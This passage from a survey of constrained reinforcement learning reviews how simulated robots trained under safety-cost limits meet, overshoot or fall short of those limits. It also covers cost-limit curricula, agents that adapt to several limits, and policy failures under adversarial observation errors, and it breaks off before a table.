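| PointGoal | 10 | 9.06 ± 2.46 | 6.62 ± 3.12 | 25 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 22.83 ± 1.85 |
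| PointButton | 10 | 7.78 ± 1.51 | 0.47 ± 0.61 | 25 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 5.59 ± 0.93 |
| PointPush | 10 | 8.88 ± 3.66 | 0.59 ± 0.41 | 25 | 25.35 ± 2.37 | 4.38 ± 2.05 |
| Hopper | 25 | 24.54 ± 6.23 | 1,683 ± 38 | 400 | 357.75 ± 35.00 | 1,683 ± 141 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 22.64 ± 5.61 | 3,128 ± 77 | 400 | 381.70 ± 58.99 | 3,400 ± 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 22.26 ± 15.09 | 2,746 ± 541 | 400 | 315.36 ± 190.69 | 2,940 ± 534 |
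| Ant | 25 | 27.75 ± 4.96 | 3,387 ± 23 | 400 | 323.48 ± 162.65 | 2,727 ± 1,055 |

On average, the policies used 93% of the tighter limits and 92% of the looser ones. Four of the sixteen average costs were over the limit. The margins at the limit of 400 were much larger in absolute terms, at 18 to 85 units, but similar as a share of the limit.

Fixed multipliers were much less accurate. On PointCircle with a limit of 25, the chosen multiplier gave a cost of 4.75. For the four legged robots, costs ranged from 0.52 to 6.31 at a limit of 25, and from 284 to 506 at a limit of 400. Spoor and colleagues attribute the smaller misses to the smoothing they applied to their curves. Another possible reason is that policies with very different costs can score almost equally well near the right multiplier.

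The PID controller's costs varied even more than gradient ascent's, from 4.10 on PointCircle to 27.47 on PointGoal, both at a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, so these results don't show that PID control is inaccurate in general. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues damped oscillations with a K_P of 1 and a K_I of 0.01, although the two groups may have scaled costs differently.

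### What the slope says about a limit

On PointGoal, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the cost by 16.5 and the reward by 16.2, or 71%. The same tightening had almost no effect on reward on PointCircle, so a limit of 10 is far more restrictive on PointGoal.

Slopes are hard to compare across tasks with different reward scales. Walker2d lost about 0.76 units of reward per unit of cost, close to PointGoal's figure, but its total reward was over a hundred times larger. Spoor and colleagues point out that a steep slope does not mean a task is harder to learn.

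The paper's PointCircle results don't fit its curve well. The curve drops steeply below a cost of about 20, but gradient ascent earned as much reward at a cost of 9.61 as at 19.94, and the fixed multiplier earned slightly more at 3.91. Smoothing may have moved the drop, or a few seeds with very low rewards may have lowered the average.

When the limit in Hopper rose from 25 to 400, the agent's cost rose from 25 to 358, but its reward stayed at 1,683. Gradient ascent lowers λ whenever cost is below the limit, and once λ reaches zero, training stops penalizing cost. The agents trained with gradient ascent didn't find the higher reward that was available, which the fixed multiplier showed by earning 1,980 at a cost of 429.

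Ant did worse with the looser limit, even though a policy trained for the tighter limit would easily have met it. The rewards at 400 varied widely between seeds, which suggests some training runs went badly. So a cost close to the limit doesn't prove that the limit is binding or that the policy is near the best one.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at several limits per task because restrictiveness varies along each curve. For example, they suggest limits of 15 and 40 for PointGoal, 20 and 150 for PointCircle, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper.

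### Limits scaled to each task

An older way to make limits comparable is to set them as a share of what an unconstrained agent incurs. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) did this for six simulated robots in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, using an algorithm called FOCOPS. FOCOPS updates its multiplier by gradient ascent but limits how far the policy can move in each round.

The cost at each step was the robot's speed, so the cost limit effectively capped its average speed. The robot would therefore have to slow down whenever the designer lowered a binding cost limit. In Spoor and colleagues' running tasks, by contrast, a robot incurs a cost only when it exceeds a speed limit.

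Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 25%, 50% and 75% of the cost that an unconstrained PPO agent incurred after a million training steps. They reported that FOCOPS learned to meet all three limits, but they published only learning curves for this test. They gave final numbers for their main experiments, which used the 50% limit. FOCOPS's final cost was between 93% and 103% of the limit on all six robots. For example, it was 102.75 against a limit of 103.12 on Ant, and 18.63 against 20.14 on Humanoid.

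They also compared four algorithms on a task where a four-legged robot has to circle inside a safe zone, with a cost limit of 50. All four ended with average costs between 49.9 and 50.4, but their rewards ranged from 391 to 966.

### An average can hide violations

A method can meet the limit on average even when many of the policies it produces exceed it. For Hopper at a limit of 25, the mean cost across seeds was 24.54, with a standard deviation of 6.23. If the costs follow a bell curve, nearly half of the trained policies exceed the limit. Under the same assumption, about a quarter exceed it on PointCircle, where the limit was also 25 and the mean cost was 19.94. A developer who trains only one policy may therefore get one that exceeds the limit.

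Choosing a policy that met the limit in training makes later violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. For each robot, Zhang and colleagues took the best seed that complied at the end of training and ran its policy on ten new random seeds. The FOCOPS policies exceeded the limit on three of the six robots, by 2% to 7%. Only Humanoid's excess was clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty (21.58 against a limit of 20.14). The task was the same as in training, so this did not test distribution shift.

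The costs of individual runs vary too. The *Case Study* from OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, plots the cost of every run during training on four tasks, with five seeds. The Lagrangian version of PPO, which uses gradient ascent, earned high rewards, but its costs swung widely and many runs exceeded the limit. PID control markedly reduced the extremes. P3O, a penalty method, had a smaller share of its runs over the limit but earned slightly less reward. OmniSafe left out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the true extremes were probably worse than the plots show.

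The case study also reports that an algorithm called CUP kept the distribution of violations below the limit. But on two other tasks, Ant and PointButton, Belouadah and colleagues measured average costs for CUP of 26.6 and 30.1 against a limit of 25.

### When agents underestimate cost

Delay in the multiplier is one cause of overshooting. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies another in the cost critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of each action.

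When a policy is over its limit, training pushes it towards actions with low predicted costs. Some of those predictions are low only by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two predictions is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. An algorithm that picks whichever action has the lower prediction therefore underestimates the cost by 1 on average, even though neither prediction is biased. The error can then spread, because the critic learns partly from its own predictions about later states.

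Gao and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost over 1,000 runs. The predictions were consistently too low for both CPO and the PID version of Lagrangian training.

Under gradient ascent, this error shouldn't keep cost above the limit indefinitely, because the algorithm sets λ from measured cost, and λ keeps rising until that cost falls. But a low prediction can delay the correction, and the agent may break the limit many times before it happens.

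Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states from recent runs and adds to the predicted cost of states that resemble them. They reported that in tests on PointGoal with limits of 0, 15 and 25, MICE adapted to each limit and complied even at 0. Adding a constant to the cost estimate instead worked less well, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3.

### Methods that stop well short

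Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the final average costs for five of them. PPO-Lag is the gradient-ascent version of PPO, and CPPO-PID is the PID version. C-TRPO tries to restrict each update to safe policies, and EPO uses a separate network to set its penalty.

| Task | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | C-TRPO | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
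| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 13.9 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 23.7 |

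Agents trained with EPO used about half their allowance on four of the five locomotion tasks, and those trained with C-TRPO used about two thirds on four of them. Both came close to the limit on the navigation tasks, where C-TRPO exceeded it three times. The kind of task may matter because a small increase in speed can push a running robot over its speed limit for most of a run. Belouadah and colleagues expect violations to be sudden and large in locomotion and more gradual in navigation.

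Agents that stayed well below the limit sometimes earned less reward. On Humanoid, EPO earned 5,746 at a cost of 13.1, while PPO-Lag earned 6,415 at a cost of 25.5. But CSPO had the highest reward on Hopper, 1,692, at a cost of only 7.1. PCPO, which takes a step to increase reward and then moves the policy back within the limit, earned 1,729 on Ant at a cost of 18.5. CPO earned 3,056 at nearly the same cost, so PCPO's margin can't explain its low reward.

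Algorithms that reuse old experience can stop short of the limit for another reason. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two of them, SAC and TD3, on 24 versions of navigation tasks with penalties for touching obstacles. Both tended to give too much weight to cost, and earned high rewards only when they came close to ignoring the penalties. Markowitz and colleagues trace this to errors in predicted value and to a tendency to concentrate on whatever is easiest to improve early in training. Their main comparison used fixed penalties rather than limits, but the same problem could explain why Tomilin and colleagues' cost-aware SAC settled at a cost of 5.4 when the limit was 25.

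Agents can also stay too far from the edge of the unsafe region. Some algorithms use a network to give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network can wrongly extend high multipliers to safe areas near hazards.

In some cases, an agent's cost is low only because it has failed to learn the task. In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, Yan (2026) trained agents on a parking task with cost limits of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, using three seeds. The Lagrangian method HPPO-Lag had costs of 0.12 to 0.15 but rewards of around −23. Yan's own method had rewards of 23 to 39, with costs of 0.85 to 1.23.

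Another method in the same test, CHPO, ended with a cost of 91.98 and a reward of 7.45 at all three limits. It minimises cost when its estimated cost is above the limit and maximises reward otherwise. As Yan explains, an estimate above 2.0 triggers the same update whether the limit is 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0, so changing the limit may not change what the agent learns.

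## Does a tighter limit teach a different strategy?

A tighter limit can teach an agent a different strategy, such as taking another route or not attempting the task at all. How often this happens is unclear, because few researchers have compared what agents do at different limits. Most researchers report only average reward and cost, which can change gradually while the agent switches from one strategy to another. These averages can also jump while the strategy stays the same, as when a running robot speeds up just enough to break its speed limit. None of the studies discussed here tested agents under changed conditions, so they provide evidence about behaviour but not robustness.

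### What counts as a different strategy

Suppose a designer tightens the limit for a sphere that rolls between goals, and its average cost falls from 30 to 10. The sphere might now go around some of the hazard zones, cross them closer to the edge, where the cost is lower, or stand still for part of each run. Average reward and cost may not be enough to tell which. Other data could:

- **Paths.** Passing a hazard on the left is different in kind from passing it on the right, because no series of small adjustments turns one path into the other without crossing the hazard. For a walking robot, the order in which its feet touch the ground is a similar test.
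- **States visited.** An agent with a tighter limit may go to places that an agent with a looser limit never enters, or it may visit the same places in different proportions.
- **Timing of cost.** An agent may use up its allowance early, save it for a moment when it earns more reward, or spread it over the run.

The delivery robot had three routes to choose from. Cutting its limit from 6 to 4 changed only how often it took the routes it was already using, while cutting the limit to 1 led it to take a route it had not used before.

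Agents can also learn different strategies at the same limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) tested five algorithms on a small navigation task with a cost limit of 5. Agents had to get as close as possible to the centre of a circular unsafe zone, and the best permitted position was in a corridor on the far side. In the easiest version of the task, only two of the algorithms, SAC-Lag and SAC-LB, produced any agents that ended up in that corridor. A researcher would therefore need several training runs at each limit to show that the limit caused a difference in strategy, and strategies would have to differ more between limits than within each one.

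### Different routes and movements

*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey) illustrates its training method with a grid world where an agent has to reach a diamond quickly and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to a hazardous square. It marks five routes, with costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a limit of 2, the routes that cost 3 and 4 are unsafe. If the higher-cost routes are also quicker, the agent has to change route each time the designer lowers the limit by 1. Its cost then falls in even steps from 4 to 0, but the costs alone don't show that it took a new route each time.

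The training method can affect the choice of route too. A typical penalty method penalises only routes that exceed the limit, but the penalty that Dey and colleagues use begins slightly below it. In simplified form, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

where x is the cost minus the limit, and β controls how sharply the penalty begins. If β is 1 and the limit is 2, the penalty is 0.69 for the route that costs 2 and 0.31 for the route that costs 1. An agent would therefore take the route that costs 1 unless the other earned at least 0.38 more reward, even though both are within the limit. The grid world is only an illustration, so it shows how a limit could change an agent's route but not how often that happens in training.

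For their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues plotted the paths of agents trained with PPO and CRPO on two tasks. PPO optimizes only reward, while CRPO increases reward when the safety cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. In Point Goal, the PPO agent went straight through hazard zones and reached 33 goals in one run, while the CRPO agent went around most of the zones and reached 31. In Point Circle, where an agent earns reward for orbiting a fixed point, the PPO agent stayed outside the permitted boundary for the whole run, and the CRPO agent made a smaller loop inside it.

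The plots compare an agent that has a limit with one that has none, so they don't show whether an agent with a limit of 15 would take a different path from one with a limit of 35. The detours in Point Goal look like a different strategy, while the smaller loop in Point Circle looks like the same manoeuvre on a smaller scale. The plots show only one run of each agent.

Tomilin and colleagues trained agents at limits of 15, 25 and 35, but reported only reward and cost. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A change of route could cause this, as it does for the delivery robot, but so could a single strategy with diminishing returns, such as running faster when each extra unit of speed adds less reward and more cost than the last. The shape of the reward curve therefore can't show whether the agents learned a different strategy at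 the tighter limit.

A similar gap exists in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark based on the video game *Doom* and designed to require more than steering around obstacles. In one task, an agent has to get to the bottom of a cave and can use either of two clearly different strategies. It can walk down a staircase, or it can leap and take damage from the fall. When the researchers trained agents with a lower and a higher limit on each task, stricter limits gave lower rewards, and on some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit. A switch from leaping to walking would produce such a result, but the reward and cost curves aren't enough to confirm that agents made this switch.

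Enlarging the unsafe region can more directly force a new way of moving. In the Spider Lift task from CRAX, a six-legged robot walks forward and incurs a cost whenever a restricted foot touches the floor. The easiest level restricts two feet, and the hardest restricts four. To keep its cost at zero on the hardest level, the robot has to walk on the two unrestricted feet, which requires a different gait. With a cost limit above zero, it could instead take a few steps with a more ordinary gait and then stop.

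### How long unsafe stretches last

Two agents can accumulate the same total cost in different ways. Eckel and colleagues show two paths with similar total costs around their circular unsafe zone. On one, the agent stays in the zone for up to 8 steps in a row, and on the other for no more than 3. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that brief visits to the edge teach an agent more about where the boundary is.

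Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), uses the longest unsafe stretch in each run:

1. For each run, divide the length of the longest unsafe stretch by the length of the run. In a run of 50 steps, a stretch of 8 gives 0.16 and a stretch of 3 gives 0.06.
2. In each batch of runs collected during training, take the largest of these values.
3. Average the results over many batches.

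The same measure could help compare agents trained at different limits. Suppose an agent crosses an unsafe zone four times per run and spends four steps inside each time, for a total of 16 unsafe steps. If the designer lowers the limit to 8, the agent could become more selective about when to cross, making only two crossings of four steps each. Or it could still cross four times but spend only two steps inside each time by cutting across a corner of the zone. Both strategies average 8 unsafe steps per run, but the longest stretch is 4 steps in the first and 2 in the second.

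EMCC counts steps, so it doesn't distinguish a step at the edge of a zone from one at its centre. Eckel and colleagues used it to compare algorithms during training at a single limit, so their results don't show whether tighter limits lead to shorter stretches of unsafe steps or just fewer of them.

### A robot hand with less room to move

Jain and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. An invisible cylinder surrounded the straight line from the hand's starting position to the ball. The hand learned more slowly when they narrowed the cylinder or lowered the limit on violations, though even the lowest limit allowed about 10 per run.

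The hand may have learned more slowly because it needed more practice to make the same movement accurately, or because it had to find a new way to reach the ball. The first explanation seems more likely, since every policy started by imitating the same 25 human demonstrations and a narrower cylinder mainly calls for a straighter reach. Jain and colleagues didn't measure the shape of the movement, though, only practice and violations. They filmed the hand early, midway and late in training, but to compare algorithms rather than limits.

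In a comparison of three cylinder sizes, with and without a cost limit, every trained policy succeeded at least 95% of the time. Tighter limits therefore did not stop the hand from doing the task, at least in the range the researchers tested.

Another constraint did get in the way. The hand also had to stay between its starting position and the ball, measured along the line joining them. When the researchers enforced this limit strictly, the hand couldn't learn to grasp the ball. Letting it go past either end by 10% of the distance solved the problem. A small change in what counts as unsafe can therefore determine whether an agent learns a skill.

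### Agents that stay where they are

The clearest example of agents learning not to attempt the task comes from *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024). In its grid world, an agent has to cross a cold river to reach a goal. Each time step in the water uses up one unit of the cost limit, and the shortest crossing takes five steps. With a limit of 5, the best policy is to go straight across, but agents trained with CPO and with the Lagrangian version of PPO learned to stay at the starting position.

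The agent could have crossed without breaking the limit, but the crossing is hard to find. An agent at the water's edge that chose at random between turning left, turning right and moving forward would move forward five times in a row only once in 243 attempts. Most of its early attempts would use up the allowance without reaching the goal, while staying put would use none of it.

Even with a limit of 4, the agent could do better than staying put. The limit applies to average cost, so the agent could cross in 80% of its runs and stay on the bank in the rest. An agent that never moves when the limit is above zero has usually failed to learn the task, although a very strict limit can make that failure more likely.

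A large penalty on cost can have a similar effect without any limit. In a HASARD task called Remedy Rush, an agent collects health items and tries to avoid poison. Tomilin and colleagues trained a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward. On the easiest level, it earned a reward of 28.2 at a cost of 6.8. On the middle level, its reward was 0.01 and its cost 0.03, so it was collecting almost nothing. An agent trained with a cost limit and a PID controller earned 32.9 on that level, at a cost of 5.2. An agent could therefore collect items there at a modest cost, but the fixed penalty had discouraged it.

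Inactivity can also be temporary. HASARD presents heatmaps of the places the PID agent visited most in Remedy Rush at different stages of training. The agent first bumped into walls at random, then roamed the map and took many risks. It next restricted its movements to reduce its cost, and only later learned to earn high rewards within the limit. Someone who stopped training during the restricted phase might conclude that the limit had taught the agent to hold back. Heatmaps like these would be a good way to compare agents trained at different limits, but these show only one agent at different stages of training.

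### Loosening the limit during training

If a tight limit prevents an agent from discovering a good strategy, a designer can start with a looser limit and tighten it gradually. Shperberg and colleagues call this a cost-limit curriculum, or CLiC. It suits training in a simulator, where violations do no real harm. Their simplest curricula follow a fixed schedule:

$$d(p)=d_{\text{end}}+w(p)\,(d_{\text{start}}-d_{\text{end}})$$

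Here p is the fraction of training completed, and w(p) falls from 1 to 0. The table shows the three schedules and the limit each one gives halfway through a curriculum that goes from 100 to 25.

| Schedule | w(p) | Limit halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | (e⁻ᵖ − e⁻¹) / (1 − e⁻¹) | 53 |
| Linear | 1 − p | 62.5 |
| Cosine | cos(πp/2) | 78 |

With each of these schedules, both CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO learned to cross the river within the limit of 5. Training directly at that limit produced a different strategy.

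On another map, the curricula made things worse. The agent could step on at most one river tile, and the best policy was to walk around the water. Agents trained directly at this limit found the detour, but agents trained with any of the three schedules ended up with a policy that broke the limit. They probably learned to wade across while the limit was loose and then couldn't switch to the detour. Both algorithms restrict how much the policy changes in each update, and small changes to a route through the river would still leave the agent wading across.

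The final limit alone therefore doesn't determine what an agent learns. Starting with a loose limit can help the agent discover a strategy it would otherwise miss, or commit it to one it later has to abandon.

Shperberg and colleagues also designed a curriculum that responds to the agent's progress. It changes nothing until average reward and average cost are both within 10% of their values in the previous batch of episodes. If the agent's cost is then within the current limit, the curriculum sets the next limit slightly below that cost, though never below the final limit. If the agent has settled on a policy that breaks the limit, the curriculum adds random noise to its actions so that it tries something else. On the map with the detour, agents trained this way found the best policy.

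The researchers then tested the curricula on three harder tasks, in which a simulated car pushes a box, drives to a goal or presses buttons among many hazards. With the Lagrangian version of PPO, the responsive curriculum raised reward by 40% to 900% over direct training, and the agents still met the final limit. With CPO, the gains were 15% to 80%, but the agents often exceeded the limit with or without a curriculum. These results cover only reward and cost, so the car may have found new routes or just become better at driving the old ones.

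A curriculum also permits more violations during training. With a linear schedule from 100 to 25, the average limit is 62.5, two and a half times the final one.

Tomilin and colleagues found similarly mixed results in CRAX when they started from a policy trained to ignore cost and then introduced the limit. On the hardest version of Walker Pathway, agents trained directly were too cautious and left much of their allowance unused. Agents that started from the unconstrained policy used more of the allowance and earned more reward. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards, every algorithm except FOCOPS exceeded the limit with this approach.

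### One agent for many limits

Some agents can adapt to a new limit without retraining. Whether this is evidence that behaviour varies smoothly with the limit depends on how the agent adapts.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called CAPS that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. In its simplest form, it trains one policy to earn as much reward as possible and another to incur as little cost as possible. The two policies share most of a neural network. At each step, both propose an action, and CAPS keeps those that satisfy

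$$C_{\text{spent}}+Q_c(s,a)\le d$$

where C_spent is the cost so far and Q_c(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking action a and then being as cautious as possible. Of the actions that remain, CAPS takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If neither action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose an agent using CAPS meets ten hazard zones in a row. Crossing a zone saves time but uses 5 units of its safety limit, while going around uses none. If its predictions are accurate, the agent crosses the first five zones under a limit of 25, or the first two under a limit of 10, and goes around the rest. The tighter limit makes it switch earlier between the same two behaviours. Under either limit, it uses its allowance as early as it can, even if crossing the last few zones would save the most time.

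Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 tasks. With the better of two learning algorithms, its average cost across three limits was acceptable on 34 tasks. Four policies worked better than two, but eight improved little on four. If every limit required its own strategy, two policies probably wouldn't do so well. Still, switching between policies at every step can produce routes that neither would take alone, so having few policies doesn't guarantee few strategies.

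CAPS stayed within the limit on 33 tasks when the limits were 20 or 40, depending on the benchmark, but on only 18 when they were 5 or 10. Very tight limits may require behaviour that CAPS can't assemble from its two policies. Its cost predictions may also be too inaccurate for tight limits, since an error of 3 matters far more at a limit of 5 than at 40.

The shared network is not strong evidence for a shared strategy either, because an agent needs to recognise a hazard whether it plans to cross it or avoid it. Sharing also changed what the policies did, and made one version of the cost-minimising policy much less cautious. On a task where a car drives to goals, that version had a cost near 0 and a slightly negative reward when the researchers trained it separately. When it shared a network with the reward-maximising policy, its cost rose to about 20 and its reward to about 0.33.

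Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, take another approach, called BCRL. They train a single policy that receives its remaining allowance, δ, as an input, and they vary that allowance at random during training. The policy may choose only actions whose lowest possible expected future cost is within δ. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the allowance changes according to

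$$\delta_{t+1}=V_c(s_{t+1})+\frac{\delta_t-Q_c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

where V_c is the lowest expected cost from the new state and Q_c is the lowest expected cost of the action before its outcome is known. Suppose the allowance is 5, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest expected cost is 10 or to one where it is 0. The average is 5, so the policy may take the action. Ignoring the discount factor γ, the allowance then becomes 10 after bad luck and 0 after good luck. In both cases it is just enough for the most cautious behaviour. The amount left therefore doesn't show by itself how cautious the agent has to be.

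On nine simulated driving tasks, BCRL had an average normalised reward of 0.69 and CAPS had 0.38, both with average costs below the limit. On eight tasks from another benchmark, their rewards were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.57. High reward in driving may depend on behaviour that switching between two extremes can't produce, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

A single network can still contain several strategies, because its output can change abruptly when its input passes some value. A researcher could easily check for this in an agent like BCRL by running it repeatedly in the same scene, with a slightly larger starting allowance each time, and recording its path. The path should shift gradually if behaviour varies smoothly, but if the agent has learned separate strategies, the path should stay much the same over a range of allowances and then jump to a different route.

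## Do policies at the limit fail worse when conditions change?

Policies that meet a safety limit in training often break it when conditions change. Whether a tight limit makes this worse is still unknown. Researchers who tested policies under new conditions generally used one cost limit per task, so their experiments can't separate the effect of tightness from other causes of fragility. Experiments that did use different limits compared routes or rewards, not robustness.

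### What would count as failing worse?

At cost limits of 1, 6 and 12, the delivery robot's best policies have average costs of 1, 6 and 10. The table shows how five changes affect those averages if the robot keeps following the same policy.

| Change | Limit of 1 (A 50%, B 50%) | Limit of 6 (B 50%, C 50%) | Limit of 12 (C always) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Every cost rises by 20% | 1.2 | 7.2 | 12 |
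| Every run costs 1 more | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Route A costs 4 more | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Route C costs 5 more | 1 | 8.5 | 15 |
| Robot takes C by mistake on 10% of days | 1.9 | 6.4 | 10 |

The first two changes, considered earlier, put the policies for limits of 1 and 6 over their limits but not the policy for the slack limit of 12. Trouble on route C, though, puts the policy for 12 over its limit by 3 units. The policy for a limit of 1 never uses route C, so trouble there doesn't affect it. It is the only one of the three that uses route A, so only it does worse if that supposedly safe route turns out to be dangerous.

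The answer depends as much on how failure is measured as on what kind of change occurs. The tightest policy has the lowest total cost in every row, even when it exceeds its limit by the largest percentage. A count of the runs that go over the limit would not show the effect of the first two changes, because half the runs exceed limits of 1 and 6 both before and after them.

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure called overshoot, which is the average cost minus the limit, or zero if the policy complies. For a policy that starts at its limit, a 20% rise in cost produces six times as much overshoot when the limit is 6 as when it is 1, while one extra unit of cost per run produces the same overshoot at both limits.

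### Small errors in what a robot senses

Mankowitz and colleagues focused on changes in physics, such as a longer pole for a robot to balance. Liu and colleagues ran the first systematic test of errors in what the robot senses. They trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged robot on two tasks each. The Run task rewards speed but has a speed limit, as in the Car-Run example. The Circle task rewards the robot for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region.

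All six policies had a cost limit of 5. After training, Liu and colleagues froze the policies and slightly altered the robots' observations, without changing where the robots really were or how fast they were moving. They chose the errors in five ways:

- at random
- to change the robot's actions as much as possible
- to change its actions as much as possible, but only in the riskiest tenth of states
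- to maximise predicted cost
- to maximise predicted reward.

An attacker can make an optimal robot violate its safety limit just by tricking it into earning more reward. The robot already follows the best policy the limit permits, so any policy that earns more must break the limit.

The table gives average costs per run. "Worst errors" means whichever of the five methods produced the highest cost.

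| Task | No errors | Random errors | Worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 81 |

Every policy met its limit when there were no errors but broke it under the worst errors. Random errors were enough to break the limit on four of the six tasks.

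On Car-Run, a run lasted 200 steps, and each step above the speed limit added 1 to the cost. A cost of 184 therefore means the car was probably speeding for about 92% of the run. Its reward rose by 11%, so someone who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

Errors of the same size could also be harmless, because a car that slows down doesn't break the speed limit. When Liu and colleagues chose errors to change the car's actions as much as possible, its reward fell to 501 and its cost was only 0.04. When they chose errors to minimise its reward, its cost was zero.

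### Close to the cost limit or close to the edge?

Liu and colleagues expected optimal policies to be vulnerable because, in theory, they use their whole cost allowance. Their trained policies don't fit that explanation well. When the errors began, the car on Car-Run had a cost of 0.16 against a limit of 5, or about 3% of its allowance.

The policies for Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle were much closer to their limits, at about 90% of the allowance, yet Drone-Circle had the smallest rise in cost under the worst errors and Ant-Circle had the smallest under random ones. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but nothing here suggests that being near the cost limit made the failures worse.

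Being near the edge of the unsafe region is a more plausible cause, at least on Car-Run. This is an interpretation, since Liu and colleagues didn't report how far below the speed limit the car drove. Their rewards allow a rough estimate, because reward on this task mostly reflects distance covered. Another car, which they trained with random errors, earned a reward of 583 under the worst errors while speeding almost all the time. The ordinary car's normal reward was 561, only 4% lower. If reward tracks speed, the ordinary car normally drove within about 4% of the speed limit.

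Results for other algorithms were similar. Liu and colleagues tested seven cars on this task, including four trained with versions of SAC that differed in how much they encouraged random actions. Without errors, all seven had costs below 0.5. Under errors chosen to maximise cost, the two fastest cars, which had normal rewards of 561 and 545, reached costs of 184 and 168. The other five had normal rewards of 435 to 530 and reached costs of 23 to 90. Higher rewards didn't always mean higher costs, since the car that earned 530 had the lowest cost under these errors, 23.

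Speed can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues penalised one car during training for changing its actions when its observations changed slightly. It earned a reward of 552, almost as much as the ordinary car, but observation errors chosen to maximise cost raised its cost to only 3.3. A car can apparently drive close to the speed limit and still be fairly robust if small errors don't change its actions much.

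The drones also seem to have failed for other reasons. On Drone-Run, errors that changed the drone's actions as much as possible raised its cost to 48, but only to 1.8 when limited to the riskiest tenth of states. Much of the harm must have begun in states that looked safe. On Drone-Circle, such errors raised the cost to 42 and cut the reward from 707 to 265, which looks more like a loss of control than a small push across a nearby boundary.

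### What the mathematical bound says

Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the harm that a sensing error can do. If the error affects a single step, the expected cost from that step onwards rises by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\,C_m\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here ε is the largest possible error, L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations, C_m is the highest cost of any step, and γ is the discount factor. The term p_s is the highest probability, over all possible actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step.

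The p_s term hardly affects the bound, although Liu and colleagues take it as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. In their experiments γ was 0.995, so the fraction in the brackets is 199, while p_s can't be more than 1. Even if keeping a distance cut p_s from 1 to 0, the bound would fall by only 0.5%, whereas halving L or ε would halve it.

If errors can occur at every step, the average cost is at most

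$$d+2L\varepsilon\,C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p_{\max}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where d is the cost limit and p_max is the highest p_s of any state. The limit appears only at the start of the formula. Lowering it by 5 lowers the bound by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged, unless training at a tighter limit also changes how sharply the policy reacts to its observations. The formula doesn't predict whether it would.

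The bound is also very loose. With γ at 0.995, it exceeds the highest cost any policy could incur once errors can shift action probabilities by about 0.13 percentage points. It therefore can't explain why one car reached 184 and another 23.

### Training with the errors in place

Liu and colleagues' remedy is adversarial training, in which the robot acts on corrupted observations while it learns and must still meet the cost limit of 5. The corruption starts small and grows during training, because strong corruption early on can stop the robot from exploring.

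They tried this with errors chosen to maximise cost and with errors chosen to maximise reward. The table shows the results for the reward-maximising errors. Both reward columns are for runs without errors.

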